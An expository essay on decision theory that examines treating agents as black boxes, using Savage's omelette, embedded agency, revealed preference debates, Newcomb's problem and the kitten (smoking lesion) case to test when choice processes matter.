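# The black-box view of agents in decision theory, and its limits for agents that are part of the world

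## What it means to treat an agent as a black box

Decision theory is the study of how to choose well when the outcomes are uncertain. It arguably began in the 1700s, when mathematicians wanted to know which bets a gambler should accept, and economics, finance and artificial intelligence now rely on it. An agent is whoever or whatever makes the choice, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a computer program. The theory contains little about the agent itself. The agent takes in information and makes a choice, and decision theorists normally leave open how it gets from one to the other.

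Engineers call a device a black box when they describe it only by its inputs and outputs. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's (2023) textbook on artificial intelligence, applies the phrase to agents. In their account, an agent's inputs include observations, past experience, prior knowledge and goals, and nothing can affect its action except by affecting one of its inputs. The black-box view leaves out what happens inside the agent but does not deny that something happens there, and much of the textbook is about those internal workings.

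For most choices, leaving out the agent's internal workings does no harm. It causes problems when the agent is part of the world it acts on, because other people or machines may then be able to predict, copy or disturb those workings.

### The parts of a decision problem

Johanna Thoma, in a survey of decision theory, uses the example of someone who wonders whether to go and live on a boat.

| | The boat is seaworthy | The boat is unseaworthy |
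|---|---|---|
| Move onto the boat | A floating home that stays sound | A floating home that storms have damaged |
| Stay at home | Life as usual | Life as usual |

The rows are options (many authors say "acts" or "actions"), the things the agent can choose, or that whoever drew up the table thinks the agent can choose. The columns are states of the world, which the agent can't control but which affect the result. Each cell holds an outcome, a description of what the agent gets from that option in that state, detailed enough to specify everything the agent cares about.

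A utility is a number that represents how much the agent wants an outcome. Suppose that life on a sound boat has utility 10, life on a damaged one −5, and life as usual 4. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities in its row, weighted by the probabilities of the states. With S₁ to Sₙ for the states, P for probability, u for utility and A(S) for the outcome of option A in state S:

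EU(A) = P(S₁) · u(A(S₁)) + … + P(Sₙ) · u(A(Sₙ))

If the chance that the boat is seaworthy is 0.7, moving onto it has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5, which is higher than the 4 for staying at home. If the chance is 0.5, the expected utility of moving falls to 2.5, so staying has the higher expected utility. The standard rule is to choose an option with the highest expected utility.

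### One policy, many decision processes

Agents often choose more than once, and what they choose depends on what they have observed. A policy is the map from inputs to outputs, regardless of what produces it. A decision process is the series of physical or computational steps that turn an input into an output. Russell and Norvig make nearly the same distinction in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of another AI textbook. They call the abstract map an "agent function" and the program that implements it on a machine an "agent program".

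Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A on the left and B on the right. Its sensors detect which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. Here are two programs for the robot.

```
Program 1: a lookup table

  A, clean  ->  Right
  A, dirty  ->  Suck
  B, clean  ->  Left
  B, dirty  ->  Suck

Program 2: a calculation

  if the square is dirty:   Suck
  otherwise, if it is A:    Right
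  otherwise:                Left
```

Program 1 finds the row that matches the input and returns the entry. Program 2 has no rows. It tests for dirt first and checks the location only if there is none. The programs take different steps and may differ in the memory they need, the time they take and the ways they fail, but their outputs agree for every possible input. They are two decision processes with the same policy. Infinitely many other programs share that policy, including one that multiplies some large numbers unnecessarily before giving the same answer.

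The table can be far larger than the program. A policy may depend on everything the agent has observed so far, so a complete table needs a row for every possible history. For the vacuum cleaner, with four possible inputs at each step, a life of ten steps needs 1,398,100 rows, while Program 2 has three lines. Russell and Norvig put the table for chess at 10^150 entries or more, compared with fewer than 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could build that table, but it is still a valid policy. They also give the example of the printed square-root tables that engineers used until the 1970s, which a five-line program on a pocket calculator has since replaced.

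An observer who sees only an agent's inputs and outputs can, in principle, recover its policy by trying every history and recording what the agent does. If the agent's behavior is in effect random, the observer has to try each history many times and estimate the probabilities. These tests can't reveal which process inside the agent produces the policy.

The process inside an agent helps determine its policy. *Artificial Intelligence AIMA Exercises* includes an exercise on whether the agent function changes if the same program runs on a machine twice as fast. It does not change if the world stands still while the program runs. In traffic it may well change, since a taxi does nothing while it is still computing, when a faster machine would already have braked. This is consistent with the black-box view, because the machine's speed matters here by changing what the taxi does, which is the agent's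 output.

### Three assumptions

The black-box view combines three assumptions that can fail separately.

One is the *fixed-options assumption*, that the inputs and the list of options are in place before the analysis starts. The boat table, for example, starts with its two rows already given. *Planning with Uncertainty*, a chapter from an earlier edition of Poole and Mackworth's book, includes among the premises of basic decision theory that agents know what actions they can carry out. Even work that studies options themselves makes the assumption. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) develops a calculus of sets of actions and of how those sets change with the level of description, but its most basic building block is still an agent that can freely choose from a set of available actions.

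The *outcome-function assumption* is that each option comes with a definite outcome, or with a definite probability distribution over outcomes. Poole and Mackworth also assume this. A function, in the mathematical sense, gives exactly one answer for every option, including the options the agent will turn down. If the boat-lover moves onto the boat, the row for staying at home still needs its entries, or there would be nothing to compare the boat with. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the places where standard models of rational agents break down, points out that decision theory depends heavily on this assumption. Decision theory's basic operation, which mathematicians write as "arg max", takes a function from actions to scores and returns the action with the highest score, so it can't be applied without such a function.

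The *process-irrelevance assumption* is that how a choice is made affects the outcome only through the choice itself. Poole and Mackworth don't list it among their premises, but the form of the table builds it in, because each cell is identified only by an option and a state, not by whether the agent chose after long thought or by tossing a coin. If two people took the same option in the same state but got different outcomes because only one had deliberated, no single entry in that cell could be right for both.

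Process irrelevance is easy to confuse with a weaker and more familiar point about what expected utility applies to. An encyclopedia entry, *Decision Theory*, explains that expected utility is a standard for assessing what a decision procedure delivers. The theory does not tell anyone to calculate expected utilities. A rational person need only act as if she maximized expected utility, and she may not even have the concept. Process irrelevance is instead a claim about the world, namely that the procedure has no side effects. If that claim is false, the standard can still be sound, but a verdict on the choice alone leaves out some of what the agent's way of choosing brought about.

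A school exam shows how process irrelevance can fail while the other two assumptions hold. The question is 7 × 8, the possible answers are the whole numbers, and the marking scheme is public. If the examiner marks only the answer, a pupil who remembers 56 and a pupil who works it out get the same mark, just as the vacuum cleaner is equally good whether it uses the lookup table or the calculation. If the examiner can also tell who worked it out, and gives marks for that, the same answer earns different marks. One can repair the analysis by counting the working as part of the answer, but that changes the list of options, and it helps only if the pupil can choose how to reach the answer, as she can choose what to write.

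When all three assumptions hold, only an agent's policy affects how well it does, so among decision processes that produce the same policy, a designer can pick the one that uses the fewest resources. The first case below satisfies all three assumptions, and each later case breaks one or more of them.

### Alexei and Emmy

In a dualistic model, the agent and its environment are separate and interact only through inputs and outputs. An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it acts on and reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the contrast with two characters.

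Alexei is playing a video game. He learns about the game only from the screen and affects it only through the controller, so to him the game is a function from button presses to pictures. He can hold in his head every game he might conceivably be playing, so he can be unsure only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself, because his brain isn't part of the game and nothing in the game can damage or change it. He can treat himself as an indivisible, unchanging atom. AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, is the standard example of a dualistic agent, one that is separate from its environment in this way.

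Emmy has no screen and no controller. She is inside the world she is trying to improve, and whatever she decides is one more fact about that world. This makes the notion of choosing the best action surprisingly hard to pin down. Alexei can compare what the game would do for each button he might press. Emmy will in the end take exactly one action, her taking it is part of the same world as everything else, and it is unclear what she would be comparing it with. She is also too small to carry an accurate and detailed model of a world that contains her. She may be able to rebuild her own mind, for better or worse. According to Demski and Garrabrant, embedded agents like Emmy:

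- do not have well-defined channels for input and output;
- are smaller than their environment;
- are able to reason about themselves and to improve themselves;
- consist of parts similar to those of the environment.

"Embedded Agency" warns against treating these as four separate problems. For instance, an environment much larger than the agent has room for copies of the agent. If a copy does whatever Emmy does, we may or may not want to count its movements among her outputs, so she no longer has a clearly defined output channel.

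The black-box view can still work for embedded agents, and everyone who has ever used a decision table was one. The person thinking about the boat is made of the same kinds of atoms as the boat, but her table works because whether the hull is sound doesn't depend on how she makes up her mind. When an agent is embedded, nothing guarantees the three assumptions, so whether they hold depends on the situation.

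How often they fail is disputed. In *Action Theory Is Not Policy Theory Is Not Agent Theory*, Cole Wyeth, a researcher who works on AIXI, proposes sorting theories by what they evaluate. Classical decision theory, which treats the decision maker as separate from the rest of the universe, is a theory of the best action. If facts about the policy can leak out and influence the environment, one needs a theory of the best policy. A theory of the best agent must also cover how the agent is physically built. Wyeth expects the assumptions of action theory to be pretty good most of the time in universes like ours, and advises designers to start from them and correct for flaws as they appear. In a sequel, *What Makes a Theory of Intelligence Useful*, he adds that a leading theory of policies does better on only a few problems, unless the agents are simple programs that can be cloned perfectly. That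 seems right for people but is less reassuring for software, which is easy to copy exactly, though Wyeth doubts that the connection between two large systems would survive small differences between them.

### Two senses of "not yet defined"

So far, the agent has always had some decision process, even if the description left it out. When people say that an agent's decision process is not yet defined, they can mean two different things.

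People who call an agent a black box may mean that nobody has designed it yet. For example, an engineer may have the body of a robot vacuum cleaner, with motors and a dirt sensor, but no program for it. Russell and Norvig write that an agent is an architecture plus a program, and this robot has only the architecture. What the robot will do is undefined because the engineer has yet to choose its program. She is outside the robot and faces an ordinary decision. Her options are finite, though very numerous for any real machine, since a machine with n bits of storage can hold any one of at most 2ⁿ programs.

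Or they may mean that the physical system is already running, but nobody has said which part of it decides. The missing piece is a way to read the system as an agent with inputs, options and a choice, and even a complete account of every atom may not supply it. The forum post *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* describes the task as drawing a box around some executing code and replacing all the low-level operations with a high-level model of an agent. The post compares this to treating a distant star as a point with a mass, which astronomers can do because the arrangement of matter inside the star makes practically no difference far away. By that test, a box is well placed if what happens inside it affects the outside only through the few quantities that the model keeps, which is close to saying that process irrelevance holds for the box.

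More than one choice of box may well pass the test. Russell and Norvig say one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 when somebody enters 2 + 2, though they see little use in doing so. They treat the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. For Poole and Mackworth, a thermostat, a team of robots and a whole society are all agents. In a heated house, one could draw the box around the thermostat, around the thermostat and furnace together, or around the family that sets the dial, and each box has different inputs and a different list of options.

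## Savage's omelette: why decision theory can ignore how a choice is made

The standard model of choice under uncertainty comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) illustrates it with a cook making an omelette. Someone else has already broken five good eggs into a bowl, and the cook offers to finish the job. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies beside the bowl and must either go into the omelette or go to waste. The cook can break it into the bowl with the others, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away unopened.

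Savage's table has no numbers, so the utilities in brackets are only illustrative.

| | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | Six-egg omelette (10) | No omelette, five good eggs destroyed (0) |
| Break into saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (9) | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed (7) | Five-egg omelette (8) |

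If p is the probability that the egg is rotten, the expected utilities are:

EU(bowl) = 10(1 − p) + 0p = 10 − 10p

EU(saucer) = 9(1 − p) + 7p = 9 − 2p

EU(throw away) = 7(1 − p) + 8p = 7 + p

The bowl and the saucer are equally good when p is 1/8, and the saucer and the bin are equally good when p is 2/3. So the cook should use the bowl if p is below 1/8, the saucer if it is between 1/8 and 2/3, and the bin if it is above 2/3.

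The calculation contains nothing about how the cook decides. One cook may estimate the chance that the egg is rotten, another may always use a saucer because her mother did, and a kitchen robot may run a program. If p is 0.3, all three get an expected utility of 8.4 from the saucer. This follows from Savage's definition of an act as a function that assigns an outcome to each state. He sees no point in distinguishing two acts that have the same outcomes in every state, so using the saucer from habit and using it after long thought are the same act, unless the thinking itself changes an outcome, for instance because the pan burns while the cook deliberates.

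The same p appears in all three formulas because the egg was already good or rotten when the cook came in, and her choice is not evidence about which it was. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) write Savage's rule in a general form that starts from a probability distribution over outcomes for each action. They remark that it is usually clear what that distribution should be when the agent and environment are separate.

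Savage considers some ways his table might look too simple. The cook may not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette. In that case there are four states instead of two, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to that question. One decision may also lead to another, since a cook with a ruined omelette has to find something else for breakfast. Savage then replaces "break into bowl" with several longer acts, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if that goes wrong, so that a chain of decisions becomes a single choice of policy.

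Taken to its limit, this would require the cook to choose a policy for the rest of her life before touching the egg. Savage calls that utterly ridiculous, and adds that people can't even plan a picnic this way. In practice they apply the theory to a "small world" that leaves nearly everything out. He could not give rules for selecting a small world and thought the choice was a matter of judgment and experience. The fixed-options assumption holds in the omelette case because somebody has already made that judgment.

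### From preferences to probabilities and utilities

Savage derives both p and the utilities from the cook's preferences between acts, even though they look like measures of what she believes and what she wants. Loosely, she prefers one act to another if she would choose it when only those two were available. Savage thought it very important that decisions, rather than answers to introspective questions, should settle what somebody prefers.

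The derivation is a representation theorem, a proof that if preferences satisfy certain axioms, one can assign numbers that reproduce them. Savage has seven axioms. In words, and leaving out some technicalities, they are:

- The agent can rank all acts, with ties allowed, and the ranking never goes round in a circle.
- If two acts have the same outcome in some states, what that shared outcome is makes no difference to which act she prefers.
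- Her ranking of outcomes does not depend on which state she is in.
- Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
- She is not indifferent between all acts.
- If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into finitely many events, each so minor that changing the outcome of either act in one of them would not reverse her preference.
- If she likes an act at least as much as every outcome another act could have, she likes it at least as much as that other act, and the same holds with "at most" for "at least".

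The axiom about shared outcomes formalizes what Savage calls the sure-thing principle. He illustrates the principle with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would win. Under the principle, the businessman should buy it without waiting for the result.

People often violate this axiom. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, describes a famous case, Ellsberg's paradox. An urn holds 300 balls, of which 100 are red and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportion. Many people would rather win £1,000 on red than on green, but would also rather win it on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". The second pair differs from the first only in that both bets also pay on blue, so the preference should not have switched.

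If an agent satisfies all seven axioms, there is exactly one probability function, and one utility function apart from the choice of zero and unit, such that she prefers one act to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. We can work out the cook's probabilities from the bets she prefers. Suppose she can win a prize if the egg is rotten, or the same prize if a card drawn from a shuffled pack is a heart. If she would rather bet on the card, her probability that the egg is rotten is below 1/4, and further bets can narrow it down. To find her utilities, we can set no omelette at 0 and a six-egg omelette at 10. If she is indifferent between a five-egg omelette and a gamble with an 80% chance of a six-egg omelette and a 20% chance of none, the five-egg omelette has utility 8, as in the table.

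This requires far more preferences than those among the cook's three acts. Savage's axioms apply to every function from states to outcomes, including an "act" that gives a six-egg omelette only if the sixth egg is rotten, which no cook could perform. The axiom about dividing up the states requires infinitely many of them, and the egg provides only two, so the model must also include something like an endless series of coin tosses.

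The theorem does not show that the agent calculates expected utilities. A cook whose preferences satisfied the axioms would have the same representation even if those preferences came entirely from habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* add that the derived numbers need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires, and that a different kind of formula may fit her psychology better. Suppose a robot stores the square of each probability and takes the square root before weighing the outcomes. It has the same preferences as a robot that stores the probabilities themselves. But if two outcomes have probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, its stored numbers are 0.09 and 0.49, which add up to 0.58, so they aren't probabilities. The representation is unique only once we choose to represent the agent as an expected utility maximizer.

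Savage called the axioms crude and shallow as predictions of what people do, though useful in suitably limited domains. He mainly wanted them as a check on his own decisions. When he noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt as uncomfortable as if he had contradicted himself, and on reflection he found that he no longer held at least one of the three preferences.

### Reasons for leaving the process out

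One reason is that the theory is meant to cover many kinds of agent. Savage's "person" can also be a family, a corporation or a nation, and he allows that the theory may fit such bodies better than it fits individuals. A corporation may choose by a vote of its board, a person by thinking it over and a robot by running a program. The three may have no interesting process in common, but we can still ask whether each one's choices are consistent. A board's choices may not be, because a board that votes by majority can prefer f to g, g to h and h to f even though each member's own ranking is consistent.

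Another reason is that people can observe choices but not minds, at least not directly. Some theorists therefore treat utility as just a measure of preference, and choice as what reveals preference. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Decision Theory and Rationality* calls this an "operational" interpretation. Even in simple cases, though, a choice may not reveal a preference. If the cook picks the saucer over the bowl, she may have preferred it, or she may have been indifferent and picked at random. Savage suggests adding a tiny bonus to one of the acts to see whether that tips the choice. He admits that this partly begs the question, because the tester must already know what counts as a tiny bonus for her.

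The strongest reason seems to be that expected utility is a standard for judging choices, not a method for reaching them. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that calculating is itself an act, and often a bad one to choose. Suppose a walker can turn left, turn right, or sit down to work out which is better and then go that way. If she already has the beliefs and desires that settle the matter, sitting down to calculate only uses time and effort before she takes a turn she could have taken immediately. A musician who tried to compute the expected utility of every possible next note would ruin the performance.

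*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* therefore treats habits, plans and rules of thumb as possible ways of meeting the standard, whereas other authors treat them as rivals to it. A cook who always uses a saucer meets the standard whenever p is between 1/8 and 2/3, which may cover most of the doubtful eggs she will see. When she uses fresh eggs from her own hens, the same habit gives her some needless washing-up.

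If the standard is separate from the process, an act can be best by the standard even if nobody could find it. The textbook gives the example of an offer of £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. Saying "181 and 457" is easy, and an ideal agent would do it, because it has no cognitive limits and knows all of arithmetic. Hardly any human could find that answer in time. The standard is still coherent, but it gives no guidance on which process a limited agent should use.

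### Whether the numbers describe anything inside the agent

Decision theorists disagree about what the probabilities and utilities are. *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Okasha, 2015) contrasts a mentalistic reading, on which they are psychologically real, with a behaviouristic reading, on which they merely represent the agent's preferences. Philosophers mostly favour the mentalistic reading and economists the behaviouristic one, which they usually call revealed preference theory.

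The behaviourist's best argument is that probabilities and utilities only need to summarise choices to be useful. Two robots with different internal workings but the same preferences get the same probabilities and utilities, and an economist who wants to predict what they will buy doesn't need to know how they differ. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer took this argument furthest in a 2008 paper defending "mindless economics", in which they treat two economic theories that imply the same choices as the same theory.

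Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists have only pots and ruins as evidence, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, choices may be the only evidence about preferences without being what preferences are. They also argue that scientists normally accept the existence of whatever their best theories refer to, such as electrons, and that the best theories of economic choice refer to beliefs and preferences.

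The argument about electrons seems to skip a step. Dietrich and List hold that anything that plays the role of a belief in guiding the agent is a belief. But a robot running on a huge lookup table could satisfy Savage's axioms without any part of it keeping track of how likely the egg is to be rotten. So the formula's success doesn't settle whether anything inside an agent plays that role.

Dietrich and List make a better argument with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who likes large apples is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and politely takes the medium. When only the medium and the small are left, he takes the small. No ranking of apples alone fits both choices. He may be following a rule of politeness, seeking the host's approval, or ranking combinations of an apple and a social setting. All three explanations fit his choices, but Dietrich and List think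 that one may be right and the others wrong. To find out which, one could ask him or look at his behaviour in other settings.

A behaviourist can accept part of this by describing the options in more detail. The guest then chooses between "the largest apple on the plate" and "an apple that leaves a larger one for somebody else". But an observer has to know how the guest sees the situation to describe his options that way. Critics have made a similar point about beliefs. If the cook breaks a rotten egg into the bowl, her choice doesn't reveal a taste for ruined omelettes unless she knew the egg was rotten.

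Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) concedes that revealed preference theorists need a limited mentalism, but only to specify the options an agent should be modelled as choosing between. Preference itself can still be a matter of choice. The cook's beliefs help determine that one of her options has a good outcome in one state and a bad one in the other, and her choice then shows whether she prefers that option. Thoma's companion paper, *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, goes further and argues that even those who want to explain choices by everyday beliefs and desires should adopt the economists' reading.

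Others object that if preferences are only patterns in choices, explaining a choice by a preference is circular. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation can work by unifying, so a pattern could explain the choices that fall under it. Beck (2024), in *The specter of revealed preference theory*, argues that none of the recent defences succeeds.

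Neither side needs a complete account of the decision process. Dietrich and List reject the idea that economists should explain choices by brain activity. They say that a cat's wanting food and believing there is food in the kitchen explains why it comes in better than tracing its nerve signals does. If somebody then puts food in the living room where the cat can smell it, we can easily adjust the first explanation. Mentalists look inside the black box for beliefs and preferences, but leave most of the mechanism unexamined.

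### Where the list of options comes from

After Thoma's concession, much of the difficulty lies in how to describe the options. The same act has many descriptions, and the choice of description can change the verdict, so it isn't enough to say that the options are whatever the agent can do. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, imagines a walker who finds a shrub with edible blueberries but suspects that they are poisonous tutsan berries. She can in fact eat a blueberry. But if the table lists "eat a blueberry" as an option, the calculation leaves out the risk of poison, and eating may come out best even if she is nearly sure that the berries are tutsan. "Eat something" is too vague, because it also covers eating a cracker from her bag, but "eat a berry from this shrub" is about right.

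In general, the description of an act should include nothing about the world that the agent is unsure of, and it should distinguish the act from every other act she could choose. One could make the first requirement exact by saying that she must be able to become certain the description is true just by deciding. Being certain that she can do what it describes isn't enough. If she knows that one of two berries is a blueberry but not which, she may be certain that she can eat the blueberry, but deciding to eat it won't tell her which berry to pick up.

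Schwarz argues that the two demands conflict. His example, from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is an experienced marksman who adjusts his posture to the wind and the quality of his rifle. He has voluntary control over thousands of slightly different ways of holding the rifle. Any description of his act that he could be sure of, such as "shoot at the target", is too weak to distinguish them. A description that gives the exact forces in his joints would be specific enough, but he has no idea what those forces are and couldn't become certain of them by deciding to shoot.

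Several philosophers, including Brian Hedden in a 2012 paper, have proposed that the real options are decisions, not bodily movements. Someone who can't rule out that her arm is paralysed should not list "raise my arm" as an option. That option would look attractive just because it implies that she isn't paralysed, which is no reason to raise an arm. Listing "decide to raise my arm" instead avoids this problem. Hedden also argues that which decisions an agent can make doesn't depend on external facts she may not know.

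Schwarz thinks this is on the right track but doesn't remove the conflict. The marksman's decision to shoot at the target is as unspecific as the description of the shot, and if he decides to exert particular forces at his joints, he doesn't know that he does. Decisions can also depend on external facts. For example, a demon might watch someone's brain and strike her down whenever she was about to decide to turn left. Hedden holds that decision theory doesn't apply to such cases, and Schwarz is inclined to agree, but he thinks their mere possibility refutes Hedden's claim about ignorance.

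Schwarz's own solution is to give each available decision a label that describes nothing. He pictures a robot with a command that normally moves it to the left. The robot's probability function includes a label for that command, and the robot learns from experience what tends to follow when it chooses the label. It may come to expect an 80% chance of moving left and a 20% chance of staying put, and it can revise those figures if the floor turns out to be slippery. Because each option has its own label, the robot can be certain which one it has chosen without being certain of anything about the outside world.

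This solution creates a problem for the black-box view. The labels stand for what Schwarz calls control states, internal states that link the agent's beliefs and desires to its movements. A complete model has to specify which control states the agent has, so it has to include a fact about how the agent works inside. An observer who records only that somebody said "yes" has a similar problem. As Schwarz notes, whether people say "yes" depends on whether the offer is a piece of cake or a saucer of mud, so the observer must first work out which function from states to outcomes the speaker takes "yes" to stand for.

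The difficulty rarely matters for everyday decision tables. "Break into bowl" leaves out the many ways of cracking an egg and the small chance that the cook will drop it. But all the ways of cracking it lead to much the same omelette, and she is about as likely to drop it if she uses the saucer, so a fuller list of options would almost never change which act is best.

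## Newcomb's problem and the kitten: when the surroundings carry information about the chooser

Unlike the choice Savage's cook made about the egg, some choices are evidence about things they can't affect. Everitt and colleagues give the example of looking at cat pictures online, which is a way to put off work and may also be a sign that the air in the room is bad.

Their model adds a hidden state, s, to the decision problem. This is some fact that the agent doesn't know when she chooses. It may influence both her action, a, and what she observes afterwards, e, which determines her utility. The probability of any combination of the three is

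P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a)

where the bar means "given". P(a | s) is the probability that an agent takes action a if the hidden state is s. If it differs between states, anyone who learns what the agent did also learns something about the hidden state, and that includes the agent.

The list of options is still fixed, but the outcome-function assumption is now in trouble. The formula above gives only the probabilities of states, actions and outcomes occurring together, not a distribution over outcomes for each action, and somebody has to decide how to get from there to what the agent should expect from an action she is still considering. Decision theorists have two main proposals:

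EDT: choose the a with the highest Σₑ P(e | a) · u(e), where P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)

CDT: choose the a with the highest Σₑ P(e | do(a)) · u(e), where P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s)

An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the option she would be most pleased to learn she had chosen. She treats the action she is considering as evidence about the hidden state and uses Bayes' rule to update her belief from P(s) to P(s | a). An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the option she expects to cause the best results, and leaves her belief about the hidden state at P(s). In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, do(a) means that an outside intervention sets the action to a. The hidden state then has no influence on the action, so we delete the factor P(a | s) from the joint probability.

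The two formulas differ only in their last factor, so they agree whenever the action gives no evidence about the state. When it does, supporters of CDT hold that an action under my control shouldn't change my beliefs about things it doesn't cause. Supporters of EDT reply that if the action is more likely in some states than in others, taking it is evidence about the state, whether or not it affects the state.

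### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case of conflict, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis of it in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already forecast her choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that she would take that box alone.

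The hidden state is whether the opaque box is full. Money in a closed box can't make anybody reach for it, so P(a | s) does not describe an effect of the money here. It stands in for whatever the predictor knew about her. Suppose that the box is full with probability 0.5, and that the probability of her taking one box is 0.99 if it is full and 0.01 if it is empty. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the box is full is then 0.99 if she takes one box and 0.01 if she takes both. If we count utility in dollars:

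EDT, one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

EDT, both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

CDT, one box: 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000

CDT, both boxes: 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000

Neither the 0.5 nor the predictor's reliability affects the CDT agent's choice. If the box is full with probability q, taking one box is worth 1,000,000q to her and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so she takes both whatever q is. Reliability does affect the EDT agent's choice, but surprisingly little, since she prefers one box as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

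To see why Savage's theory can't settle the matter, one can try to draw his table. If the columns are "the box is full" and "the box is empty", taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each column. But the columns could also be "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong":

| | The prediction is right (0.99) | The prediction is wrong (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
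| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Taking one box now has an expected value of $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of $11,000. The two tables contain the same four outcomes, but they hold different things fixed to meet Savage's requirement that column probabilities be the same for every row. Whoever draws up the table has therefore already chosen between the causal and the evidential answer.

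The predictor can also make the process-irrelevance assumption false. Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the player to choose at random. A player who takes one box because of a coin toss will therefore probably get nothing, while a player who takes one box after thinking it over will probably get a million. Without that stipulation, the predictor responds only to what the player will choose, so two programs that always take one box do equally well if it can predict both.

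Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or both. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey with 931 responses, in which 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one. In a 2020 survey, the figures were 39.0% and 31.2%. Everitt and colleagues think that problems with this structure are fairly common, even though the story is fanciful, because people often try to predict whether a spouse will be faithful or an employee trustworthy. These predictions are rarely perfect, but if the stakes are high enough, they only need to be a little better than chance for the problem to arise.

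### The kitten

In another problem with the same structure, EDT looks worse. A parasite makes people unwell and also makes them more likely to pet cats. Somebody hands the agent a kitten. Petting it is pleasant and can't give her the parasite, but she may already be infected. Should she pet the kitten?

In an older version, a genetic lesion causes both smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. *Smoking Lesion*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, calls that version needlessly confusing because readers know that smoking does cause cancer, and it recommends the parasite version instead.

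Everitt and colleagues give petting a utility of 1 and the parasite a utility of −10:

| | Infected | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Pet the kitten | −9 | 1 |
| Don't pet it | −10 | 0 |

Half of all people are infected, and 80% of the infected pet the kitten, compared with 20% of the healthy. The probability of infection is therefore 0.8 for someone who pets it and 0.2 for someone who doesn't.

EDT, pet: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

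EDT, don't pet: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

CDT, pet: 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4

CDT, don't pet: 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5

The EDT agent doesn't touch the kitten because she wants to avoid bad news about her health, even though touching it wouldn't affect her health. The philosopher David Lewis called this "managing the news".

Everitt and colleagues hold that a decision theory should be judged by whether its followers win, meaning that they get the most utility. They count taking one box and petting the kitten as the winning choices, and conclude that neither theory is the final answer. But they seem to use two different tests. One-boxers win in that they end up richer on average than two-boxers. People who pet the kitten end up worse off on average than people who don't, and win only in that each of them would have been even worse off without petting it. Two-boxers also win by this second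 test, since each of them would have had $1,000 less by taking one box.

One can perhaps defend both verdicts by asking whether the agent's way of deciding influences her surroundings. The predictor responds to the way she decides, so if she had been a different kind of decider, she would probably have found something different in the box. Someone who resolved never to touch a kitten, however, would be just as likely to have the parasite. Functional decision theory is one attempt to build this difference into a rule of choice.

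### Noticing the desire

The philosopher Ellery Eells defended EDT by arguing that an agent who knows her own mind would not make the mistake with the kitten. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the idea with a "tickle", a reliable signal of the hidden state. Suppose you feel a tickle in your left little finger exactly when the opaque box is full. Once you know whether you feel it, your choice of boxes gives you no further evidence about the million.

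In real cases there is no such tickle, but Eells thought that the agent's own beliefs and desires could serve as one. He assumed that a hidden cause can lead a rational person to an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act the best one available. If she knows what her beliefs and desires are, she already has all the evidence that her act could provide. With T for what she has noticed about herself,

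P(s | a, T) = P(s | T)

so the last factor in the EDT formula no longer depends on the action, and EDT and CDT agree.

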